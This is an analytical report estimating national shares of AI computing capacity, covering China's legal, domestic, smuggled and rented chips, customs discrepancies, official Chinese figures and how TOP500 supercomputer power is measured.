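A modest difference in coverage could produce this change artificially. If China's true share had stayed at 20%, it would have had a quarter as much capacity as everyone else combined. A listed share of 40% implies two thirds as much, so the list would show 40% if it covered Chinese systems 2.7 times as well as the rest. That is a smaller difference in coverage than the one between Meta and Apple. Missing American capacity could have the same effect, and the list has few of Google's TPUs because Google rarely publicizes them.

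A single machine can also change countries' shares. In June 2021, the leading system on the list was China's Sunway OceanLight, with 1.7 times the 16-bit performance of the top American machine a year earlier. Even in 2025, removing Colossus would lower the American share from 75% to 70% and raise China's from about 16% to 19%.

The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data through July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. It leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because too little is known about Chinese plans.

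The gap between American and Chinese capacity depends heavily on the unit. Pilz and colleagues write that American capacity is almost nine times China's, but their totals give a ratio of 7.7 in H100e (850,000 against 110,000) and only 4.8 in 16-bit FLOP/s. They calculate H100e at the lowest precision each chip supports, so they count a chip with no 8-bit mode at its slower 16-bit speed. China's 110,000 H100e would be about 190,000 if measured at 16 bits, which suggests that most of its listed capacity was in chips of this kind. Since the American, Chinese and EU systems add up to 1.01 million H100e, China's share in that unit can't be more than 11%.

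### Allocating sales to owners

Another approach starts from the chip sales figures and works out who bought the chips. Coverage is much less of a problem, because sales figures include chips in data centers that nobody has located. But NVIDIA's accounts don't show who ends up with the chips it sells through server makers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips, using analysts' estimates, company disclosures, capital spending and Epoch's own studies of large data centers. Google's holdings are among the easier to estimate because most are its own TPUs. At the end of 2025, Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, including almost 4 million in TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or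 capacity they rented abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that rise may be an artifact of the data, like China's peak in 2022. The data on Google's and Amazon's own chips start late, so the early totals omit older chips that these two companies owned and make the five companies' early share look too low. Any Huawei chips missing from the early totals would have the opposite effect.

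Ownership figures don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, and Google and Meta use only part of theirs to develop and run frontier AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates chip use separately for five developers, mainly from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
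|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of all the capacity sold by then. The American share by use is therefore at least 31%, if Google DeepMind counts as American (its headquarters are in London, but its parent company is in California). The estimates don't cover other countries. Counting capacity by user instead of owner makes little difference to the US total, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from other American companies. It makes much more difference for a country whose developers rent abroad.

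### Following chips through customs

Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors in AI chips, so most of them have to cross a border to reach their users. For each country, the basic sum is

chips that stay = chips produced + imports − exports

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's database of AI chip imports, launched in October 2026 and updated on November 12, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The production data matter most for China, because chips made and installed in the same country don't pass through customs.

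Customs records mostly give dollar values, which are hard to convert into chip counts. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. Based on the sales trend in the previous section, the world added about 12.8 million H100e in those six months. If 72% went to the United States, it paid about $15,500 per H100e. This is plausible, since a B200 costs about $14,700 per H100e, excluding the rest of the server, and Google's chips cost much less. But an American share of 60% would imply $18,600 per H100e and a share of 85% would imply $13,200, which are also plausible. The import total also includes ordinary servers. The total is therefore consistent with the 72% estimate but does little to confirm it, and a useful estimate would require knowing which products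 were in the shipments.

A count limited to the customs category for chips would miss most imported chips, because many enter inside finished products that customs officers record as servers, phones or cars. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) illustrates the gap for semiconductors of all kinds. If the United States uses a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10%, it must import the other 15%, yet it reports only about 3% of world chip imports.

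Counting servers as well as chips risks counting the same chip twice. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) found that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of American trade in AI-related products, and that Mexico is important for both imports and exports. A chip could enter the United States, leave for assembly in Mexico and come back in a server. Subtracting exports corrects for this only if both countries record the shipments properly.

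Importing and exporting countries sometimes record different values for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. An estimate based on Malaysia's records would count most of those servers in Malaysia instead of China.

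### Why the shares differ

The table compares the results. Its second row converts the first into H100e, and the shares in that row are approximate because the paper gives no world total in H100e.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, 16-bit | Location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| The same list, in H100e | Location, March 2025 | about 80% | about 10% | about 10% |
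| Epoch AI, chip owners | Ownership, end of 2025 | more than 71% | just over 5% | less than 24% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

Five American companies own 71% of capacity, counting what they own anywhere in the world. It is a coincidence that this is close to the 72% located in the United States, which includes capacity under any owner. The full American share by ownership must be higher than 71%, because that figure leaves out companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI alone would add about 3 percentage points if it owned most of the capacity it used. It makes sense for the American share to be higher by ownership than by location, since American companies also build data centers abroad.

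The estimates of China's share differ between 15% and 10% mostly because they use different units. The gap between the 10% share by location and the 5% share by ownership is probably due to missing data. The ownership figure leaves out chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. It also leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about 3 points at Epoch AI's median estimate. The difference in definitions would tend to make the ownership share higher than the location share, because only the ownership share counts chips that Chinese companies own abroad. The estimates also cover different periods, so some of the gap could be real change.

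The American share is fairly certain because two sources with quite different weaknesses, a list built from public announcements and an estimate built from customs records, both put it between 70% and 80%. China's share is much less certain in relative terms, because the highest estimate is three times the lowest.

### The other countries

Much less is known about the remaining capacity. Pilz and colleagues list 50,000 H100e in the European Union in March 2025, one seventeenth of the American total. They suggest multiplying national totals by 5 to 10 to allow for missing systems, which would give the EU 250,000 to 500,000 H100e. Britain, Germany and Japan used to be major supercomputing countries but now have only small shares.

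Customs records suggest that considerably more capacity has gone to these and other countries than the list implies. If 18% of the current world total is outside the United States and China, that is about 7.5 million H100e, more than the whole world had at the end of 2024. Recent growth may explain some of the difference from the list's 10%, since Bresnick reports that American-designed chips are increasingly going to data centers in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The list may also miss capacity in these regions because it relies on public announcements.

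The Gulf states' AI computing capacity is especially hard to estimate because so much of the evidence is about plans, and announced capacity is a poor guide to installed capacity. In its chart of planned clusters, for example, the Federal Reserve includes projects with no stated year in the total for 2030. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are investing in AI data centers, but as of early 2025 Pilz and colleagues judged most government-backed projects outside the United States and China to be small compared with the leading American systems. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

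### From state to private ownership

Within countries, companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of AI supercomputers. On the list by Pilz and colleagues, the private share rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest belongs to joint projects or to private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold. Colossus, a company system, cost about $7 billion, while the most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each.

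The growth in the private share is better supported than China's apparent rise. If the list had included public and joint systems twice as often as private ones throughout, the true private share would still have risen from about 57% to 89%, a large increase though smaller than the list shows. A government preparing a declaration would have to get most of its figures from companies.

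## Why do estimates of China's computing capacity disagree?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing capacity range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they include different chips. Chinese companies buy foreign chips legally, buy chips designed in China, buy foreign chips smuggled in despite US export controls, and rent chips in other countries. Company accounts cover the first two fairly well, but smugglers don't report their sales and cloud providers rarely name their customers.

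*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates each part separately, up to roughly the end of 2025. The last column below adds up the parts and expresses the result as a share of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by then.

| Part | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Running share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2% |
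| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 14% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

These figures support the idea that missing data explain the gap between Epoch AI's two estimates of China's share. Legal imports and Huawei's chips alone come to 5.8%, near Epoch AI's estimate by ownership. Adding smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers raises the total to 9%, near its estimate by location.

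The interval for the total is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the interval is about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

A second ChinaTalk author estimated demand, meaning the capacity China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing. Their agreement makes a tenfold error less likely, but the inputs are so uncertain that such a close match is partly luck. ChinaTalk claims to be right only within an order of magnitude.

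### Legal imports and domestic chips

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's computing capacity because the sellers are public companies. China bought about 198,000 NVIDIA A100s before the United States restricted them in October 2022. NVIDIA then designed weaker chips to fit the rules. China bought the A800 and H800 until the rules changed in October 2023, and the H20 until they changed again in April 2025.

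The H20 shows how much the choice of unit matters. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but they count as only 224,000 H100e because NVIDIA cut the chip's arithmetic speed. NVIDIA left the chip plenty of memory, however, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. China's legal imports would look several times larger if measured by capacity to serve users.

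Since December 2025, the United States has also allowed sales to China of the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic. These sales have hardly changed the total so far. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of domestic chips, and outsiders' estimates of its output have varied widely. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire deliberately made an aggressive assumption of 800,000, and Epoch AI now uses the same number as its estimate for that year.

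Estimates disagree partly because the number of processor dies made can far exceed the number of finished chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei also had a stock of nearly 3 million dies that TSMC had made for it illicitly in 2023 and 2024. An estimate based only on Chinese factories would have missed these.

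For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is more than all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's total. Half of the 1.5 million are a model with slower memory, so the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output less than it did before.

Ratings also overstate these chips' performance. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's 910C as 0.77 H100e, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that it performs about 60% as well as an H100.

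### Chips rented abroad

Rented capacity is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and has the weakest evidence. Renting is generally legal under US rules if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. ChinaTalk lists known projects and gives each a range. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and there are hints in tender documents about data centers in the United States and Europe. ChinaTalk then uses a simulation to add up the ranges and applies a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

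This part could also shrink quickly. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their NVIDIA chips. China could therefore lose a large share of its capacity without any chips moving, which can't happen with the other three parts.

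Estimates that add smuggled chips to rented capacity can easily count the same chip twice. In late 2025, NVIDIA audited the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips it had imported. An estimator who counted the missing 50,000 as smuggled and all 136,000 as rented would count those 50,000 twice. A chip can also be both smuggled and rented. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents showing that the developer Moonshot AI rents banned NVIDIA servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

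The simplest way to avoid this is to sort chips by location first. Chips inside China then count as legally imported, domestically made or smuggled, regardless of who uses them, and only chips outside China count as rented.

### The official figure

The Chinese government publishes its own total for "intelligent computing". Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports that a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put it at 788 EFLOPS (788 × 10^18 FLOP/s) at the end of June 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the figure as 16-bit. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion FLOP/s at that precision, so 788 EFLOPS equals about 796,000 H100e. If it were an 8-bit figure, it would equal half as many.

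*智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), by CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, divides computing power into general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity. Intelligent capacity comes from graphics chips and other AI processors, so the total for intelligent capacity should exclude ordinary servers and state supercomputers such as LineShine. This single number doesn't show how much capacity comes from old, slow or smuggled chips.

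The official figure of 788 EFLOPS also cannot be compared with scores on the TOP500 list. Those scores come from Linpack, which measures what one machine achieves on one problem with 64-bit numbers, while the official figure covers equipment all over China at 16 bits, presumably at its rated speed. The precision alone makes a large difference, because an H100's 64-bit rating is only about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rating. The official figure is about 1,800 times the Linpack score of Japan's Fugaku, 0.44 EFLOPS, but this does not mean that China had the capacity of 1,800 Fugakus.

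Officials have since published much higher figures. The table converts them on the assumption that all are 16-bit.

| Date | Official figure (EFLOPS) | Published by | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | Industry ministry | 796,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1,607,000 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry | 1,902,000 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry | 2,208,000 |
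| End of June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,425,000 |

Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports without comment that capacity doubled in the second half of 2025. That increase, equal to 811,000 H100e, is hard to explain with new chips. Huawei added about 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Two quarters at that rate, plus Epoch AI's estimate of everything smuggled in that year, would total about 740,000. The research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. Growth then slowed to 18% in the first quarter of 2026, based on the figure in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and to 16% in the second.

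A likely explanation is that officials started counting more of the existing equipment. The ministry has been building a national monitoring system for computing power, which China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) describes as in place by September 2026. If officials did widen the count, the official growth rate for late 2025 is weak evidence of how fast China was acquiring chips.

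The two figures for June 2026 come from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) and the Internet Info Agency (2026). They differ by 10%, or about 217,000 H100e, which is nearly the combined capacity of all the H20s China bought. Xinhua also gives a utilization rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide. This probably measures occupancy, since large AI workloads typically reach only about 40% of a chip's rated speed.

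At the end of 2025, the official total was 1.6 million H100e, between ChinaTalk's estimates of 1.36 million for legal and domestic chips and 1.82 million with smuggled chips added. The official count may include some smuggled chips, or it may include none of them but many older processors that ChinaTalk leaves out. The official total is therefore a useful check on estimates of total capacity, but not on estimates of smuggling.

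### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the most detailed public estimate, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Of this total, 480,000 came in 2025, up from 159,000 in 2024. The report assumes that every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so it estimates the flow at each end.

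Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 alleging that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted or disappeared. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In the larger one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The other is Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, which count as 111,000 H100e because most were from the Blackwell generation.

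Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false or overstated. It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate (interval 61–94%) and allows for the chance that chips in particular cases never reached China. It also raises the total to account for smuggling that goes unnoticed, dividing by a detection rate with a median of about 25%.

Nearly all the uncertainty in this method comes from the detection rate, as a rough version of the calculation shows. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the rest gives 191,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives 612,000, not far from the 530,000 in Epoch AI's full simulation. A detection rate of 80% would give 191,000 and a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, close to the ends of Epoch AI's interval for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

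Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but the central estimate still depends on an analogy with other crimes. The range is also a little unclear, since the main text gives 10–80% and a footnote gives 10–60%.

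The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and vendors can advertise. Following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Middle values of about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give roughly 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors sell 82% of the total (interval 57–96%), which raises the estimate in this example to about 145,000.

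For both years combined, this method gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two medians are fairly close, but the upper end of each interval is about nine or ten times the lower end, so the intervals would have overlapped even if one method had been badly wrong.

Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is fully justified only if the methods' errors are independent. But the methods share some evidence. Several small cases appear in both lists, and the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times reported for spring 2025 may include Supermicro's servers.

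The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI confirm each other less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS market model. All three also depend on what information becomes public. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents after the Supermicro case became public.

Power provides a separate check on the Supermicro case. Grunewald reports that the $2.5 billion of servers went to a Bangkok firm and would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the case, half of them B200s. Those chips would draw about 140 MW at the IT power per chip worked out earlier. One little-known firm is therefore very unlikely to have been running them all in Thailand.

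### The gap in the trade records

Customs data offer evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on indictments. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China, a gap that Juniewicz considers consistent with smuggling on that scale. Importers in China have little reason to hide a purchase that is legal there, while exporters in Malaysia who lack a permit have a good reason to mislabel the shipment. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a shipment whose owners had declared the servers as electric components.

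At the same dollar value per chip as in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling by all routes. If the importers declared black-market prices, which can be twice as high, the total would be closer to 90,000.

Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. Nanos and colleagues point out that China records where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send them. If a Malaysian factory sold ordinary servers to a dealer in Singapore who sold them on to China, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. This effect can be very large. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Smaller gaps arise because import values usually include freight and insurance and because goods shipped in December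 may arrive in January.

The customs category also includes general-purpose servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues respond that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia have averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for general-purpose servers. This is good evidence for 2026, when the average price rose sharply, but much weaker evidence for 2024–25, the years Juniewicz's comparison covers, when cheaper servers could have made up more of the trade.

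A surge in imports is even weaker evidence by itself. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware noted that buyers were stocking up before a new US rule took effect, and that Malaysia may simply have been building data centers.

Searching the records for chips by name finds far less, probably because few smugglers write the product name on the form. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap with Malaysia alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

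### Do the newest estimates agree?

SemiAnalysis has published a figure that sounds much larger. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted NVIDIA chips had ended up in China, not counting models designed for the Chinese market. The firm repeated the figure in December. The estimate comes from its proprietary supply-chain model, and it is unclear what period or kind of power the figure covers. Converting it to H100e gives very different results depending on the kind of power and the chip.

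| If 1.5 GW means | All H100s | All B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.1 million H100e | 3.2 million H100e |
| IT power | 1.0 million H100e | 1.8 million H100e |
| Facility power, PUE 1.4 | 0.7 million H100e | 1.3 million H100e |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted 1.5 GW into "up to 1.5 million" chips. That allows 1 kW per chip, which leaves little or nothing for the rest of the server. Based on IT power, which includes the whole server, 1.5 GW would supply about 1 million H100s or 720,000 B200s.

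Epoch AI's estimate also has to be extended to late 2026, because it stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's 2025 rate, the total would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by then. Nanos and colleagues estimate that public statistics show about $11 billion or more in suspicious trade for 2026. That would buy roughly 600,000 H100e and bring the total to about 1.3 million if all of it reached China. Either total agrees well with SemiAnalysis's 1.5 GW if that figure means IT or facility power. If it means the power of the chips alone, SemiAnalysis's estimate is about two to three times as high as Epoch AI's extended median, which is still possible given the width of Epoch AI's interval.

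Grunewald claims that smuggled and rented chips together make up "almost half" of China's capacity. ChinaTalk's medians for the end of 2025 put the share at 52%, or 55% with Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure. Adding Huawei's expected output, the 40,000 H200s and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate, while leaving rented capacity unchanged, gives 49% for the end of 2026. These estimates are consistent with the claim, but they are too uncertain to test it well. With legal and domestic chips held at their medians, ChinaTalk's ranges for smuggled and rented chips allow a share anywhere from 37% to 70%.

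The same sum gives China about 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2026. That is 9% of a projected world total of 52 million, down from 15% a year earlier on the same basis. Growth in rented capacity and in the output of smaller Chinese designers would raise the figure, but China would need more than 3 million additional H100e from those two sources in one year to keep its 15% share.

### What NVIDIA has said

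NVIDIA no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled, but it has given no figure for how many. In May 2025, its CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In written testimony, he maintained that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

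The unresolved Megaspeed case directly affects the estimates. NVIDIA said in the fall that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, and Huang later said that it had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling. NVIDIA had told US officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Huang testified that the company was still investigating.

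If all the chips are outside China, the rough calculation for Epoch AI's diversion method falls from 612,000 to about 430,000 H100e, and any that Chinese companies use should be counted as rented capacity. However, Grunewald cites a newer allegation that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The Information reported it, based on two people who know the executive. That is more chips than Epoch AI's entire database contains, though the two counts may overlap.

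Malaysia's review of past AI chip shipments may provide better evidence. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies will help with the review. Records that tracked individual servers from port to data center would show how much of the $3.2 billion gap was AI hardware, which the trade totals can't show.

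## How much power do national supercomputers draw, and how is it known?

Many state-run supercomputers are easier to assess than AI data centers because their operators publicly report measured power to the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers published every June and November since 1993. These machines are small compared with the largest AI sites, but their figures show how accurate voluntary power declarations can be and how much they can omit.

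### What an entry contains

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, China, currently leads the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. Its entry lists a power draw of 42,220 kW, measured at Level 1, the lowest of three quality levels. The entry also gives the machine's processor, network, software, number of cores and theoretical peak speed. It includes the machine's score on Linpack, the 64-bit benchmark that decides the ranking, and the size of the problem it solved.

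Dividing the score by the power gives the energy efficiency:

2,198.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 42,220,000 W = 52.07 billion FLOP/s per watt

A companion list, the Green500, ranks machines by this number.

The run's duration can also be calculated from the entry. Linpack solves a system of N equations, which takes about ⅔N³ operations. LineShine's N was 37,647,359, so its run took 3.56 × 10^22 operations, or about 4.5 hours at its listed speed. At 42.2 MW, the run used about 190 MWh. For the 2024 run by El Capitan, the leading American machine, this method gives 6,306 seconds, the same time reported in *El Capitan*, a page of technical notes on the machine.

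Other figures can be checked against each other in the same way. LineShine's processors have 304 cores each, so its core count implies 45,360 processors. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives 690 W per processor at peak speed, or 31 MW for all of them. That leaves 11 MW for memory, networking and power conversion, which is plausible. The equations would have filled 11.3 million gigabytes of memory, which fits within the roughly 13 million that Dongarra gives for the whole machine. An operator inventing an entry would have to make all these figures consistent. However, the figures probably all come from the operator, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are true.

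### The leading machines

The table gives the June 2026 figures from TOP500 (2026). They are still current, because TOP500 (2026) reported on November 16 that the top ten had not changed. One exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

| Machine | Country | Linpack score (exaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
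| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55.0 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26.2 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63.3 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 0.442 | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 0.435 | 7.1 | 61.0 |

Companies own the other three machines in the top ten. The Italian energy company Eni owns two, which draw 8.7 MW and 8.5 MW. The third, Microsoft's Eagle, has no power figure.

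Power draw is a poor guide even to Linpack speed. Aurora draws two and a half times as much power as JUPITER Booster but has almost the same Linpack score, and Fugaku draws slightly more than El Capitan but runs Linpack at a quarter of the speed.

The five fastest supercomputers together draw about 151 MW. That is roughly 1.5% of the 10 GW that the world's AI chips needed according to the January 2026 estimate, and less than 1% of the 20 GW or more needed to run complete AI data centers. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has nearly seven times as much IT power as the five combined.

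### How operators measure the power

Both lists use a method from the Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group (EE HPC WG). The table summarizes the rules in the group's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*. A node is usually one server, and the solver phase is the part of the run that counts toward the score.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
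|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes metered | All; or at least 40 kW; or the largest of 10%, 2 kW and 15 nodes | The largest of one eighth, 10 kW and 15 nodes | All |
| Time covered | Solver phase | Solver phase and whole run | Solver phase and whole run |
| Network | Metered or estimated | Metered or estimated | Metered |
| Storage and other equipment used in the run | Not required | Metered or estimated | Metered |
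| Permitted meter error | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Idle power | Optional | Required | Required |

At Levels 1 and 2, operators can meter some of the nodes and scale up the result. An operator that meters a quarter of the nodes, for example, multiplies the reading by four. It must choose the nodes at random and can't swap in parts that use less power. If the operator estimates the network's power instead of metering it, it must use the manufacturer's maximum, which tends to make the total too high.

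The 40 kW option lets a center meter only a small fraction of a very large machine. LineShine has two processors per node, so its run used 22,680 nodes at an average of about 1.9 kW each. The Shenzhen center could have met the Level 1 rules by metering just 22 of them. LineShine's entry doesn't give the number metered.

None of the levels requires operators to count the building's cooling plant or the electrical losses before power reaches the machine. The rules cover only cooling inside the computer, such as fans, so the listed figure is close to IT power and lower than facility power. LineShine's site would need about 46 MW with a PUE of 1.1 and 59 MW with a PUE of 1.4, not counting any storage that the Level 1 figure leaves out.

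### How wrong the weakest level can be

Level 1 rules used to be much looser, letting operators meter as little as one sixty-fourth of the nodes for only a fifth of the middle 80% of the solver phase. *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose and colleagues, 2015) found that the choice of when to measure could change the result by up to 20%, and that sampling too few nodes could change it by another 10–15%.

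Measured power depends on when in a Linpack run it is measured, because the problem shrinks as it is solved and the processors have less to do. The effect is strongest on machines with graphics processors (GPUs). Piz Daint, a Swiss machine with GPUs, averaged 874 kW in the first fifth of the solver phase and 698 kW in the last fifth. On Sequoia, a large American machine without GPUs, the difference was only about 3.5%. Some operators took advantage of this by choosing a favorable interval, which lowered the reported power of the Japanese machine TSUBAME-KFC by 10.9%.

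To work out how many nodes an operator should meter, Scogland and colleagues compared the power of individual nodes or their components on six systems. The standard deviation was about 1.5–3% of the mean. For a large machine, the number of nodes needed for a given accuracy with 95% confidence is approximately

n = (1.96 × relative standard deviation ÷ accuracy)²

If power draw varies across nodes with a standard deviation of 2.5%, estimating a machine's power to within 1% requires metering 24 nodes, however large the machine is. So even if the Shenzhen center metered only 22 nodes, the sampling error would be about 1%, provided it chose them at random. A biased choice could cause a larger error, because software can identify the processors that run at the lowest voltage, and on one German cluster fan settings alone changed a node's draw by more than 100 W.

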